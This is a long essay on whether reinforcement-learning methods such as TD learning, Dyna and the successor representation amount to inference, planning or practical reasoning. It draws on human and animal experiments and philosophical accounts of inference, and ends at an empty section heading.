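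DQN, which learned to play Atari games, also trains on stored steps, yet researchers classify it as model-free. It uses them to update its values but never looks up what a move would lead to before making it. Whether a store of past steps counts as a model therefore seems to depend on how the program uses it as well as on what it contains.

Animals may replay experience too. Some cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, fire when a rat is in a particular place. Kool and colleagues note that these cells repeat their firing sequences while the animal rests or sleeps, which could be the brain's version of Dyna.

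They also report an experiment by Samuel Gershman, Arthur Markman and Ross Otto, who looked for the effects of such a process in people. It had four phases:

1. People learned that in state 1, action A led to state 2 and action B led to state 3.
2. They learned that A paid more than B.
3. They started directly in states 2 and 3, and learned that state 3 was the better one.
4. They chose between A and B again, knowing that only this first choice would now earn money.

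A TD learner would still prefer A, because it never went from state 1 to state 3 after learning how good state 3 was. Someone planning at the moment of choice would also prefer A, since the payoffs in states 2 and 3 no longer counted. Only a learner like Dyna should move toward B, because imagined steps from state 1 to state 3 would already have raised B's stored value.

People did move toward B. A distracting task during the third phase weakened the effect, but a distracting task during the final choice made no difference. A short rest before the final choice strengthened the effect. These results suggest that people revised their values before they had to choose and then relied on the revised values. If that revision was reasoning, the choice itself may have involved very little reasoning.

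Russek and colleagues note that a Dyna learner does no better than an ordinary Q-learner if it has too little time for replay or meets a truly new situation.

### The successor representation

Another way to get some of the benefits of a model is to learn where a policy leads, separately from how rewarding those places are. Peter Dayan proposed this in 1993. The successor representation is a table of how often the agent can expect to be in each state in future, with later visits counting for less:

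M(s, x) = E[Σ γᵗ · 1(Sₜ = x)], starting from S₀ = s

Here s is the present state, x is any state, and 1(Sₜ = x) equals 1 if the agent is in x at step t and 0 otherwise. The value of a state is then the expected number of visits to each state multiplied by the reward there:

V(s) = Σ M(s, x)R(x)

R(x) is the average reward for leaving x. The agent can learn M with a TD update:

M(S, x) ← M(S, x) + α[1(S = x) + γM(S′, x) − M(S, x)]

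This is the ordinary update for state values with the reward replaced by a 1 whenever the agent is in x. For the corridor, with γ at 0.9, the finished table is:

| Starting from | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If leaving C earns a reward of 1, the value of A is 0.81, as before. If the reward moves to B, the agent can multiply again to get 0.9 for A without taking a step. The column for C matches the earlier table of true values because only a visit to C earned a reward then. In effect, the agent learns a separate set of values for every place a reward might be. For the 47-square maze, this would take 2,209 numbers.

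The successor representation passes the four-box maze test that the Q-learner failed. Once the agent finds that the best box now holds 1 instead of 4, it recalculates and turns right at the start, for an expected reward of 3. But it can use new information about rewards only for places its current policy might take it. Suppose the reward in the right-left box rises from 2 to 10. The agent has learned to turn right at both of the second junctions, so its table predicts no visits to that box, and the increase has no effect on its first turn.

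The agent does worse when the paths change. Suppose the best box still holds 4, but an experimenter seals the passage to it and starts the agent at the second junction, where it discovers the change. The agent corrects its predictions for that junction, but its predictions for the original start still include a visit to the box, so it still goes left from there.

Russek and colleagues found both patterns in simulations based on Tolman's experiments. In one, an agent explored a maze without rewards, and the researchers then repeatedly placed it at a spot with a reward. If the agent used the successor representation, its values immediately led along the shortest path from the start. An agent with ordinary TD values could not do this, even when it could look one step ahead. In the other simulation, the agent with the successor representation learned about a new barrier while standing next to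 it. When it returned to the start, its values still led toward the barrier, whereas an agent with a full model would have taken the detour.

Whether this is planning depends on whether M counts as a model. Russek and colleagues call it "a sort of long-run transition model", and it predicts which states will follow. But because M adds up visits over the whole future, the agent can't tell from it which state each move leads to. The agent chooses by multiplying and adding, without tracing a route. An agent that learns this table entirely by TD updates can apply an outcome's current value to a choice it made earlier, which is much of what the devaluation test is used to detect.

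### Which changes people adapt to

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad et al., 2017) tested whether people rely on something like the successor representation. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, which models this kind of experiment, describes the design. People first saw two sequences of three pictures, each sequence followed by a different reward. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards swapped or the third pictures swapped along with their rewards. Finally, they said which of the two first pictures they would rather start from.

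Both changes reverse the right answer, but different learners should respond to them differently:

| Learner | Rewards swap | Paths swap |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free, with stored values | Keeps its old preference | Keeps its old preference |
| Successor representation | Changes | Keeps its old preference |
| Full model, searched at the moment of choice | Changes | Changes |

Momennejad and colleagues found that people changed their preference more readily when the rewards swapped than when the paths did, as the successor representation predicts. But people did adapt somewhat to the new paths, which they couldn't have done with the successor representation alone. They may combine it with a search through a model, or use replay to keep it up to date.

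The difference between the two conditions isn't enough to show how people store what they know, because a planner with a full model would also adapt less to a change of path if it learned more slowly about paths than about rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes a simulated planner of this kind for comparison, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for paths.

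### Joining fragments of experience

TD learning may also combine pieces of old routes into a new one, as planning can, but without a model. Researchers call this stitching. Suppose an agent once walked from a shed to a well and then to a dead end, and on another day walked from a gate to the same well and on to a rewarded exit. No reward followed the visit to the shed, so Monte Carlo learning gives the shed a value of zero. Q-learning gives a high value to the step from the well to the exit. When it next updates the step from the shed to the well, perhaps by replay, some of that value passes back to the shed. The agent can then go from the shed to the exit, a trip it has never made.

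Many researchers regard stitching as a particular strength of TD methods. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, described stitching as the ability to handle new combinations of familiar starting points and goals. They argued that methods based on supervised learning shouldn't be expected to do this, even with very large networks and datasets, and proposed altering the training data to encourage it. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) adds stitching to supervised learning by another method that uses neither a model nor TD-style updates.

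The example of the well depends on two paths crossing at exactly the same state, which happens often in a small maze but rarely in a realistic setting. There, a neural network has to treat similar states alike, and this might allow stitching without TD learning.

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, tested this with a simulated agent that carries boxes around a grid. The agent sees the present arrangement of boxes and the arrangement it should produce. They compared TD and Monte Carlo methods, including two algorithms that they ran in both versions, on two tasks:

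- **Quarters:** in training, the agent moves boxes from one quarter of the grid to a neighbouring quarter. In the test, it has to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do by combining two familiar moves.
- **Few-to-many:** in training, some of the boxes are already in place. In the test, the agent has to move all of them.

With a single box in the quarters task, DQN trained by TD learning was almost perfect in both training and testing, while the Monte Carlo methods did much worse in testing than in training. The usual view predicts this. But DQN did worse as the number of boxes increased, and with four boxes it never succeeded in the test. One cause was that it sometimes carried a box straight toward the opposite quarter while the others were still at the start, creating an arrangement that never appeared in training.

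The results differed in the few-to-many task, where agents trained on moving two boxes out of three. Most of the Monte Carlo methods did nearly as well in the test as in training, and the TD versions did slightly better. The Monte Carlo version of DQN did poorly, probably because it explored too little.

Network size mattered more than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo. When Bortkiewicz and colleagues replaced a network of two 256-unit layers with a much deeper one with 1,024 units per layer, the gap between training and test performance shrank for both kinds of method. They tested only a simple grid with a reward for complete success, so the balance might be different elsewhere. Still, some agents learned to combine familiar tasks without passing value from one estimate to another. A network can produce a new route from old pieces by treating similar situations alike, so such a route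 is not good evidence that an agent used TD learning, let alone that it planned.

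## Whether a value update is an inference

In the corridor's second episode, the agent raised its estimate for B from 0 to 0.225 because B had led to C, which had an estimate of 0.5. A person who took the same step in words would be making an inference: B seemed worthless, but it has just led to C, which is worth something, so B is probably worth something too. The program starts from the same information and reaches a similar conclusion, but philosophers disagree about what else an inference requires. The question here is only whether this step is an inference, regardless of what the agent later does with the new estimate.

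### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, describes an inference as a movement of thought, as when someone believes that it rained last night and so comes to believe that the streets are wet. It isn't enough for one thought to cause another. Boghossian imagines a gloomy person who, whenever they think they are having fun, then thinks that there is a lot of suffering in the world. The second thought depends on what the first was about, but the person hasn't inferred it, because having fun isn't their reason for believing that there is suffering.

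Boghossian's solution is the taking condition, which requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that. The premises then become the thinker's reason for the conclusion. We can judge that reason as good or bad and hold the thinker responsible for reasoning well or badly.

A TD update meets only part of this. We can judge it as good or bad, since 0.225 is a sensible estimate for B if 0.5 was a sensible estimate for C. But Boghossian points out that we can also call someone's digestion good or bad without holding them responsible for it. He excludes machines because we blame their designers or users for their mistakes, and he excludes the unconscious processing behind vision because the person doesn't control it. He also doubts that animals qualify, since he requires that a thinker could have done otherwise. The TD program doesn't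 meet that condition because it can't skip an update.

The program also doesn't take the target to support the new estimate. The formula moves the estimate toward the target, but the table contains no information about the formula. Boghossian allows the taking to be tacit. Someone who has used a phone for years unlocks it without thinking about the steps, but can recall them if the phone doesn't respond. The program has no such understanding to fall back on, and it applies the formula the same way however badly its predictions turn out.

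John Broome's account doesn't mention taking. He defines reasoning as "a rule-governed operation on the contents of your conscious attitudes" (quoted in Siegel, *Inference without Reckoning*). A TD update applies a rule to numbers that stand for expected reward, but we have no reason to think that a table of 188 numbers has conscious attitudes. It is also unclear whether the program follows the rule or merely conforms to it, as a planet conforms to the law of gravity. Unlike the planet, the computer executes a written instruction. But someone who follows a rule can usually misapply it, notice the mistake and correct it, and the program can't.

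### Carroll's regress

In 1895, Lewis Carroll published a dialogue in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion. The taking condition faces the same problem. Suppose someone believes that it rained and that rain makes the streets wet. If they must also believe that these two facts support the conclusion that the streets are wet, that belief looks like a third premise. They then need to believe that all three premises support the conclusion, which adds a fourth, and so on, so they never reach the conclusion.

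Boghossian thinks there are two regresses, one about how a thinker comes to take the premises as support and one about how taking them as support leads to the conclusion. He answers the first by saying that the thinker just has an intuition that the conclusion follows. For the second, he compares the thinker to a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left and, when it does, plays one without inferring anything from the intention. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, doubts the first answer because an intuition that the premises support the conclusion still involves accepting a supposed fact, so it seems to need support of its own.

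Whatever the best reply, a thinker must at some point move from premises to conclusion without a further premise that permits the move. The TD program does this at every update. Storing the statement "a high target supports a higher estimate" alongside the values wouldn't help, because the program would need another rule to use it. So the update can still be an inference without a stored justification. But the gloomy person also moves between thoughts without a further premise, so something else must separate inferences from other transitions.

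### Accounts that ask for less

Siegel proposes that inference is a distinctive way of responding to information, and that people often infer without knowing what they are responding to. In one of her examples, someone queuing at a post office comes to think that the clerk is kind. The person is responding to the clerk's tone of voice, facial expressions and way of handling packages, but couldn't name any of these as the reason. How well founded the judgment is still depends on those features, so if they are poor evidence of kindness, the judgment is poorly founded.

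TD updates show the same kind of dependence. Suppose a designer gave C a starting estimate of 100 for no reason and left B at 0. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.5, the first step from B to C would raise B's estimate to 45, which would be as unfounded as the 100.

Siegel also distinguishes inference from association. Someone who associates salt with pepper may think of pepper after any thought about salt, whether the thought was that the soup needs salt or that salt stops roads from freezing. The concept of salt triggers the next thought, regardless of what the person believed about salt. A TD update, by contrast, depends on the estimate for C as well as on the fact that C came next. If the estimate had been 0.9 instead of 0.5, B's would have risen further. Psychologists classify TD learning as associative, but it isn't association in Siegel's sense.

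Siegel's account is harder to apply in another respect, because it concerns inferences that reflect well or badly on the rationality of the person who makes them. She sets aside the processing in early vision, which doesn't reflect on anyone's rationality. The maze program is little more than a table and a few rules, so it is hard to identify a subject whose rationality its updates could reflect on.

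Laukaityte and Colombo (2025), in *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, define inference as moving from some representations to another in a way we can evaluate as rational or not, given information that matters to the organism. They don't require a person to make the inference, and they expect the definition to cover some processes inside people, some animals and perhaps some artificial systems. A transition is more rational the better it exploits regularities in the surroundings, and speed and economy count in its favour. TD learning does well by this standard, since it needs little memory and learns from every step. It fits less well with their view that rationality and representation are rooted in the needs of living things, because a programmer can change what the maze program gets rewarded for by editing one line.

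Laukaityte and Colombo place inference and mere causation at opposite ends of a continuum. In a comment on their article, Paul Bello objects that this may be wrong, because conscious reasoning seems to depend on abilities that a system either has or lacks. If there is a continuum, we can easily call the TD update a low-degree inference, but that label is not very informative until we know which features of reasoning the update has.

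McHugh and Way (2016), in *What is Reasoning?*, identify reasoning by its aim of arriving at fitting attitudes, such as true beliefs. They reject Broome's account because it rules out too little. As *Goodness-Fixing Isn’t Good Enough* summarises their view, reasoners need only be sensitive to whether their reasoning serves this aim, and don't have to think of it as doing so. With a table and a fixed policy, TD(0) has something like this sensitivity, because new experience tends to correct its estimates and they converge on the true values. But when its estimates are bad, the program corrects only the estimates, not its way of updating them. McHugh and Way also treat reasoning as conscious and active, which the update isn't.

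The closest fit may be the account by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*. For them, the core of inference is a transition that follows a rule built into the mind's architecture, which the thinker doesn't need to represent. They argue that such a transition already involves an implicit form of taking. The TD formula is built into the program's architecture in this way. However, they require the transition to be between discursive representations, which are structured like sentences. We could read the entry for C as "C is worth 0.5", with a subject and a predicate, but the program can't negate this or combine it with another entry into an "if" statement. Newen and Sreckovic, in *Rethinking Inference*, deny that inference needs either language or explicit rule-following, which would make the lack of sentence-like structure less of an obstacle.

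Animals without language might instead infer by judging how similar a new situation is to familiar ones. A neural network can do this, unlike a table of values, but the similarity comes from how the network represents states, not from the update rule.

Psychologists who study animals use "inference" more narrowly. Melis explains that they contrast it with associative learning, which improves gradually, and treat success on a first attempt as a mark of inference. In an experiment by Josep Call, an ape saw that there was food in one of two cups behind a screen, but not which one. Call then removed the screen and showed the ape that one cup was empty. Many apes immediately chose the other. A tabular Q-learner would have no useful values for this situation at first, so it would choose at random. It would have to learn by trial and error to choose the right-hand cup when the left one was empty,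 and learn the reverse separately. By this standard, TD learning is clearly not inference.

### What eight episodes support

The strongest case for calling TD learning inference comes from a small prediction problem in Sutton and Barto. Someone observes eight episodes of an unknown process that has two states, A and B:

- One episode starts in A, moves to B with no reward, and ends with no reward.
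- Six episodes start in B and end immediately with a reward of 1.
- One episode starts in B and ends immediately with no reward.

Without discounting, the best estimate for B is 3/4, since six of the eight visits to B earned a reward of 1. The best estimate for A is less obvious. It could be 0, because the only episode that visited A earned nothing, or 3/4, because A led to B, and B is worth 3/4.

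Monte Carlo learning gives the first answer and TD learning gives the second, provided that both use batch updating. In batch updating, the program goes through all the episodes, adds up the changes its rule calls for, makes them all at once, and repeats this until the estimates stop changing. For TD, that happens when the errors for each state add up to zero:

B: 6(1 − V(B)) + 2(0 − V(B)) = 0, so V(B) = 3/4

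A: V(B) − V(A) = 0, so V(A) = 3/4

The Monte Carlo estimate for A fits the data perfectly. But Sutton and Barto expect the TD estimate to predict new episodes better if the process is Markov, meaning that what happens after B doesn't depend on how the process reached B.

In general, batch TD converges on the values that would be exactly right if the most likely model of the data were true. In this example's model, A always leads to B, and B gives a reward of 1 three times in four. A statistician could build that model and calculate the values from it, but TD reaches the same values without building it. For n states, building the model can take memory on the order of n², while TD needs only on the order of n.

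This supports a fairly strong argument that a value update is an inference. A person who looked at the eight episodes and answered 3/4 would have made a good inference. Batch TD gives the same answer, and would give a different one if the episodes supported a different one. It therefore meets one of Melis's conditions for inference, which is that it must be no accident that the conclusion rests on premises that support it.

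A system can reach the answer a reasoner would reach without inferring it, as a marble does when it rolls to the lowest point of a bowl. The defender of TD can reply that the marble has no representation of the bowl, whereas the program works with estimates about A and B. This reply depends on whether those estimates, and the errors that change them, have content.

The argument also doesn't apply to a single update. An ordinary TD learner that started with estimates of 0 and went through the eight episodes once, in the order listed, would give A a value of 0, as Monte Carlo does. It would update A only in the first episode, when its estimate for B was still 0. If that episode had come last, the estimate for A would have moved part of the way toward B's. To get 3/4, the learner has to go back over the episodes, as it can with replay. The repeated process is therefore a better candidate for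 an inference than a single update.

The answer of 3/4 also depends on the Markov assumption. If passing through A lowered the reward that follows B, 0 could be right. A person might consider this possibility, but the program's formula builds in the assumption by using the same estimate for B wherever the agent came from. Carroll's regress suggests that every reasoner relies on some rules without stating them as premises, but a person can sometimes state such a rule and question it.

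### Objections and replies

An update takes no other beliefs into account, which is one reason to deny that it is an inference. Suppose the observer learned that the equipment had been faulty during the episode that started in A. They would probably disregard that episode, but the TD program would give it full weight.

People often fail to use relevant information too. Siegel describes a virtual-reality experiment in which people sorted blocks and had to put the tall yellow ones in a particular place. Some blocks shrank after people picked them up, and many people still put them with the tall ones, but nobody would conclude that these people never make inferences. A designer can also include more information in the program's state, such as whether the equipment is working. These replies show that an inference can draw on a narrow range of information. But unlike people, who can bring in a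 consideration that nobody prepared them for, the program can use only what its designer included in the state.

Another objection is that the program can't withdraw a conclusion when it loses the reason for it. B's estimate rose to 0.225 because C's was 0.5. If C's estimate later fell to 0, B's would remain at 0.225 until the agent next left B. Melis holds that someone who infers a conclusion from premises must be disposed to give it up if they reject a premise, unless they have other grounds for the conclusion. The program lacks this disposition, and it keeps no record of what each estimate was based on.

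People often forget their evidence and keep the belief, so a missing record doesn't settle whether an update is an inference. A better reply is that other programs use the same update and do withdraw their conclusions. In prioritized sweeping, when C's estimate falls, the program looks up which states lead to C and updates them next. Batch TD also revises its estimates when a premise is removed. If we deleted the episode in which B gave no reward and ran the program again, its estimates for both A and B would rise to 6/7. Again, the arrangement of many updates behaves like reasoning, but a single update doesn't.

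The last objection is that TD learning can go wrong without limit. Suppose a program uses a single adjustable number, w, to estimate the values of two states. Its estimate is w for the first state and 2w for the second, so it can't change one without changing the other. The first state always leads to the second with no reward. If the program updates only on this step, the rule becomes:

w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w

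With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, every update multiplies w by 1.08. If w starts at 10, this is what happens:

| Updates | Estimate for the first state | Estimate for the second state | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| 1 | 10.8 | 21.6 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 21.6 | 43.2 | 17.3 |
| 100 | About 22,000 | About 44,000 | About 17,600 |

Each update is supposed to bring the first estimate closer to its target, but it raises the target more than the estimate, so the gap widens. A smaller α would only slow this down. If the program also learned from the steps that leave the second state, those updates would pull w back down.

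Sutton and Barto say the danger comes from combining three features, which they call the deadly triad. The program estimates values with a formula or network instead of a table, updates estimates from other estimates, and learns from a different mix of steps than the policy it is evaluating would produce. Instability can be avoided if any one of the three is missing. Q-learning can diverge too, although in 2018 Sutton and Barto knew of no case where it had diverged while the agent followed an ε-greedy version of the policy it was learning.

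Divergence is a poor reason to separate learning from reasoning, because planning can diverge in the same way. In an example by Leemon Baird, every reward is 0, so the true value of all seven states is 0. The program could represent these values exactly, but its estimates still grow without limit, even when it has a complete model and averages over every possible next state. If working out values from a correct model is reasoning, then reasoning can diverge too.

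People's inferences can also lead to ever-higher estimates. In a property bubble, buyers may pay more because they expect prices to rise, and then treat the higher prices as evidence of a further rise. They are reasoning, though badly. However, divergence does count against the program on McHugh and Way's account, which requires sensitivity to whether the reasoning serves its aim. The program continues exactly as before when the estimates in the table above reach the thousands, whereas a buyer might at least question whether a price was plausible.

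### Whether a TD error can be mistaken

Most of these accounts treat inference as a transition between representations, so they apply to TD learning only if its value estimates represent something. These estimates seem to do so, because each is about the expected return from a state and is wrong if the average return from that state is different.

Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, agree that value estimates are representations but argue that we should judge them by how much reward they lead to, not by their accuracy, because their purpose is to guide action. For example, if two moves are worth 1 and 0.9, an agent that values them at 10 and 5 will still choose the better one.

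This makes sense for an agent that chooses, but it can't cover every case. TD(0) learns about a fixed policy, so its estimates have no effect on how much reward the agent gets. The weather forecaster who uses the same rule gets no reward at all. In these cases, the estimates can be judged only by their accuracy. Because they can be accurate or inaccurate, moving from one estimate to another could at least be an inference about the world.

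It is less clear what the TD error represents. If it meant that the old estimate was wrong, it would often be false. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, state A leads half the time to B, which always earns 1, and half the time to C, which always earns 0. The true values of A, B and C are 1/2, 1 and 0. A program with the correct estimates still gets an error of +1/2 or −1/2 every time it leaves A.

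Minimizing the squared errors would move the program's estimates away from the truth. The program would value B at 3/4 and C at 1/4, which would halve the average squared error. A positive error is therefore better read as "this went better than estimated", which is true when A leads to B. That reading can be wrong if the estimate for the next state is wrong. When the driver reached the car, the error indicated that the trip from there would be quicker than estimated, but it was slower.

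Something like the TD error also occurs in the brain. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from monkeys' neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. At first the neurons fired when a monkey got an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead. If no juice came, their firing dropped below its usual level at the moment the juice was due. A TD error likewise rises when the prediction improves and falls when an expected reward doesn't arrive.

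The philosopher Nicholas Shea argued in 2014 that such signals are metarepresentational, meaning that they represent something about another representation, in this case the stored value. The taking condition also involves thinking about one's own thoughts, since it requires a thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion. But the error in TD learning represents how far an estimate was from its target, without representing the target as a good reason to change the estimate. A monkey's dopamine neurons also respond without the monkey deciding anything, so Boghossian would class the process with unconscious visual processing.

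### Inference in the statistician's sense

Statisticians use "inference" for any method of estimating something unknown from data. Suppose a lever pays 1 or 0 with an unknown probability, and every probability is equally likely at first. The best initial estimate is 1/2. After one win, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives 2/3, and after a second win it gives 3/4. We can write these results as corrections of the old estimate:

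1/2 + 1/3 × (1 − 1/2) = 2/3

2/3 + 1/4 × (1 − 2/3) = 3/4

A TD update for a state that ends the episode has this form, with a step size that shrinks as evidence accumulates. So some TD updates are exact Bayesian inferences, and the value batch TD computes from the eight episodes is a standard statistical estimate.

Planning can be inference in this sense too. In 2012, Alec Solway and Matthew Botvinick proposed that the brain might plan by assuming that it will get a reward and working out which actions would make that likely. Suppose turning left in a maze leads to food 80% of the time and turning right 20% of the time. If an animal is equally likely to turn either way at first, the probability that it turned left, given that it got food, is 0.8. Using 0.8 as the new starting probability and repeating the calculation gives 0.94, and further repetitions bring it close to 1, so the animal should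 turn left.

The calculation starts from an assumption that may well be false, since the animal hasn't got any food yet. It could still be an inference in the philosophical sense, because Boghossian allows people to reason from suppositions. But a spreadsheet could do the same calculation. In statistics, "inference" describes how an estimate relates to a model and some data, whether a person, a program or a brain region produces the estimate. Boghossian uses the word for something a thinker does, even when the thinker does it badly. A gambler who sees five tails in a row and concludes that heads is due has made an inference in his sense, though no sound statistical method would support it.

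## Whether acting on learned values is practical reasoning

Once the maze program has learned its values, choosing a move takes very little computation. On one square of its route, the values might be 0.60 for going forward, 0.57 for each of two moves into a wall, and 0.54 for going back. They differ because a move into a wall wastes one step and going back wastes two. The program finds the largest value and goes forward. Even if the updates that produced these values were inferences, they happened before the choice, so the choice has to qualify as reasoning on its own.

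Philosophers call reasoning practical when it ends in an action or an intention rather than a belief. It usually starts from something a person wants and a belief about how to get it.

### What practical reasoning requires

On the belief-desire account, which owes its modern form to a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson, someone acts for a reason when a desire and a belief together cause the action. A woman wants coffee and believes that the café on the corner sells it, so she walks there. Neither state would move her alone, and each can combine with other states to produce different actions. If she were trying to give up coffee, the same belief would keep her away from the café. An ant that carries a dead nestmate out of the nest may instead have a single state that both registers the corpse and triggers its removal.

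This account leaves open how much has to happen between the pair of states and the action. In *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning*, Papineau (2001) describes means-end reasoning as considering where various courses of action would lead and choosing the one that best suits one's purposes. His example involves many more steps. He needs a haircut and won't have another chance for two weeks. The barber down the road will want to talk about philosophy, so he had better go to the one in Camden Town. The tube will be crowded, but it's a nice day and the walk takes only 20 minutes, so he should put on these shoes. To decide on the shoes, he has to combine several beliefs, perhaps for the first time.

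In *Human Minds*, Papineau asks what this adds to simpler ways of choosing. He allows that even simple animals make a rudimentary practical inference. A hungry fish sees food and has a disposition to snap at food when hungry. The disposition carries the information that snapping gets food, because the fish inherited it from ancestors that fed themselves that way. But an animal that stores information only in such dispositions can't combine two pieces of it. Papineau imagines a primate that shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws apples at predators when it has some. If a predator appears when there are no apples around, nothing prompts the primate to shake a tree.

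A Q-learner in the primate's place does better, but only because of its update. Suppose its state records whether a predator is near and whether it has apples. It has learned a value of 1 for throwing apples at a predator, but has never met a predator while it had none. The first time it does, all its values for that state are zero, so it picks an action at random. If it shakes a tree, it enters a state worth 1. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.5, the value of shaking rises to 0.45. Even if the predator wanders off before the Q-learner throws anything, the Q-learner will shake the tree next time, although shaking has never driven a predator away in its experience. The update combined the fact that shaking a tree yields apples with the fact that throwing them drives predators away, and the later choice only compares 0.45 with zeros.

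A model doesn't guarantee success here either. Dyna-Q's model lists what followed each move in each state, so it has no entry for shaking a tree with a predator near. To work out the trick in advance, a program would need to generalize what it learned about trees while it was hungry, and then trace both steps when the predator appeared.

Rats seem able to do something of this kind. Papineau discusses an experiment by Anthony Dickinson in which hungry rats got dry pellets by pressing a lever and sugar water by pulling a chain. When the rats were later thirsty, they didn't at first favour the chain. But once they had drunk the sugar water while thirsty, even in a different place, they pulled the chain more. Dickinson concluded that they had combined two sentence-like pieces of knowledge. Papineau agrees that they made an inference, but thinks they could have made it by linking two dispositions,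 one to want sugar water when thirsty and the other to pull the chain when they wanted sugar water.

A tabular Q-learner whose state included its thirst and its location would fail this test. Drinking elsewhere would change the values for that other place, but the Q-learner would have no record linking those values to the chain. So it doesn't meet even Papineau's undemanding account of the rats, which requires them to represent pulling the chain as leading specifically to sugar water.

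Papineau (2001), in *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition; Why Animals Cannot Think*, also proposed a different dividing line, that people can learn a new means by observation, whereas animals learn only from first-hand experience. However, *Human Minds* reports that Japanese quail copied another quail's pecking or stepping on a treadle only if they had seen it get food for doing so, which suggests that they too can learn a means by observation. The proposal also wouldn't help to identify reasoning in programs, because a Q-learner can update its table from a record of another agent's moves and rewards as easily as from its own, and it still chooses by comparing stored numbers.

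### Whether an action value is a belief about an outcome

On the belief-desire account, the natural candidate for a belief is the action value itself, since it can be accurate or inaccurate. But it doesn't specify what the program will get, or how likely it is to get it. Suppose each of two levers can deliver one prize:

| Lever | Chance of the prize | Worth of the prize | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
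| Left | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The action value is the chance of getting the prize multiplied by the prize's worth. A person who knew both figures for each lever and then lost half their interest in the left-hand prize would lower the left lever's value from 1 to 0.5 and choose the right one. A Q-learner stores only the two action values, both 1. It can't identify which factor has changed because it never stored the factors separately, which is why this kind of value learner fails the devaluation test.

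Beliefs can be vague in this way, though. A walker whose friend recommends the left path can believe that it will turn out well without knowing whether it leads to a view or a pub, and that belief gives the walker a reason to go left. An action value could likewise be a belief that a move will turn out well. The desire would then be a standing desire for reward, which the program has only in the sense that it always picks the action with the highest value.

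The person on the path can use their belief in more ways than the program can use its action value. They might remember that this friend likes steep climbs, and turn right instead. They could also use the friend's remark to decide where to take a visitor. The program can use its 0.60 only to rank moves on that square and to update its values for earlier moves. The philosopher Ruth Millikan coined the term "pushmi-pullyu" for representations that describe a situation and direct a response at the same time, as the ant's might. An action value is a little more flexible, since the program compares it with other values before choosing a move. But a thermostat also compares two numbers before it turns on the heating, so a comparison alone is weak evidence of reasoning.

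At most, the program infers "this move will bring the most reward, so I'll make it". This has the form of a practical inference, but the program makes the same inference for every choice, with different numbers, and it already connected the move with the reward when it learned the move's value.

### Acting for reasons

According to Butlin, artificial reinforcement learning systems in general have minimal agency, and those that search forward through a model also act for reasons.

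The four-box maze suggests why searching might matter. The program with a model turns right because it represents that turning right twice leads to a box containing 3, and that no other box contains more. That representation helps cause the turn and also counts in favour of it. If the program learned that the box was empty, it would immediately turn left or choose another box. The value of 3 that a Q-learner assigns to turning right also counts in favour of the turn, but it leaves out the fact that makes turning right a good idea.

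R-Max, an algorithm Butlin describes in his earlier paper on goals, works like the program with a model. It keeps one table of where each move leads and another of the reward in each state. Before it acts, it works through every sequence of moves up to a fixed length, adds up the expected rewards, and takes the first move of the best sequence, a process Butlin calls reasoning. With four moves available and five steps of lookahead, that makes 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences for a single choice.

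By contrast, Butlin thinks DQN, the Atari player, does little reasoning when it chooses. Its moves still have an instrumental explanation, because training strengthened them for the scores they later led to. In DQN the learning process responds to the connection between means and end, whereas in R-Max the choice itself does. He adds that Monte Carlo control, which averages the returns that followed each move, is even less explicitly sensitive to this connection than Q-learning, but he still counts it as sufficient for agency.

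On Butlin's view, a system can also search without being an agent. Some translation programs use beam search, which starts with a few likely first words, extends each into several possible sentences, and compares them before choosing one. Butlin denies that such a program is an agent because it doesn't choose a sentence for its effect on what it will have to translate next. He also denies that a program is an agent if it plans with a supplied map but has learned nothing. If only agents can act for reasons, that program may do a lot of reasoning about how to get out of a maze and still not act for reasons. This seems odd, and someone who cares mainly about reasoning could drop the learning requirement and keep the search requirement.

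Others require for agency what Butlin requires for acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (*Mind & Language*, 2026) holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) also describes model-based deliberation as a hallmark of genuine agency across several disciplines. By these standards, the maze program isn't an agent. The disagreement is partly about the word "agent", since all these views distinguish programs that model the results of their actions from programs that don't.

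A more important question is how much acting for a reason requires. Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, holds that someone who acts for a reason is aware of it as a reason and cares whether the action is rational, as well as whether it succeeds. R-Max doesn't meet this condition, because it computes that a sequence brings more reward but doesn't assess whether that justifies taking it. On Hurley's much less demanding account in *Making Sense of Animals*, an animal can have its own reasons without any concept of a reason, provided that its perceptions don't lead to fixed responses and that it can try another means to an end when one fails.

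The Q-learner partly meets Hurley's criteria. It has several means to one end, since it can reach the exit from any square it has learned about and will eventually take another route if one stops working. But it can't use those means for a different end, because every number in its table is an estimate of return under the current rewards. And when the table is fixed and the agent makes no random moves, it responds the same way every time it is in a given square.

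### Intention without planning

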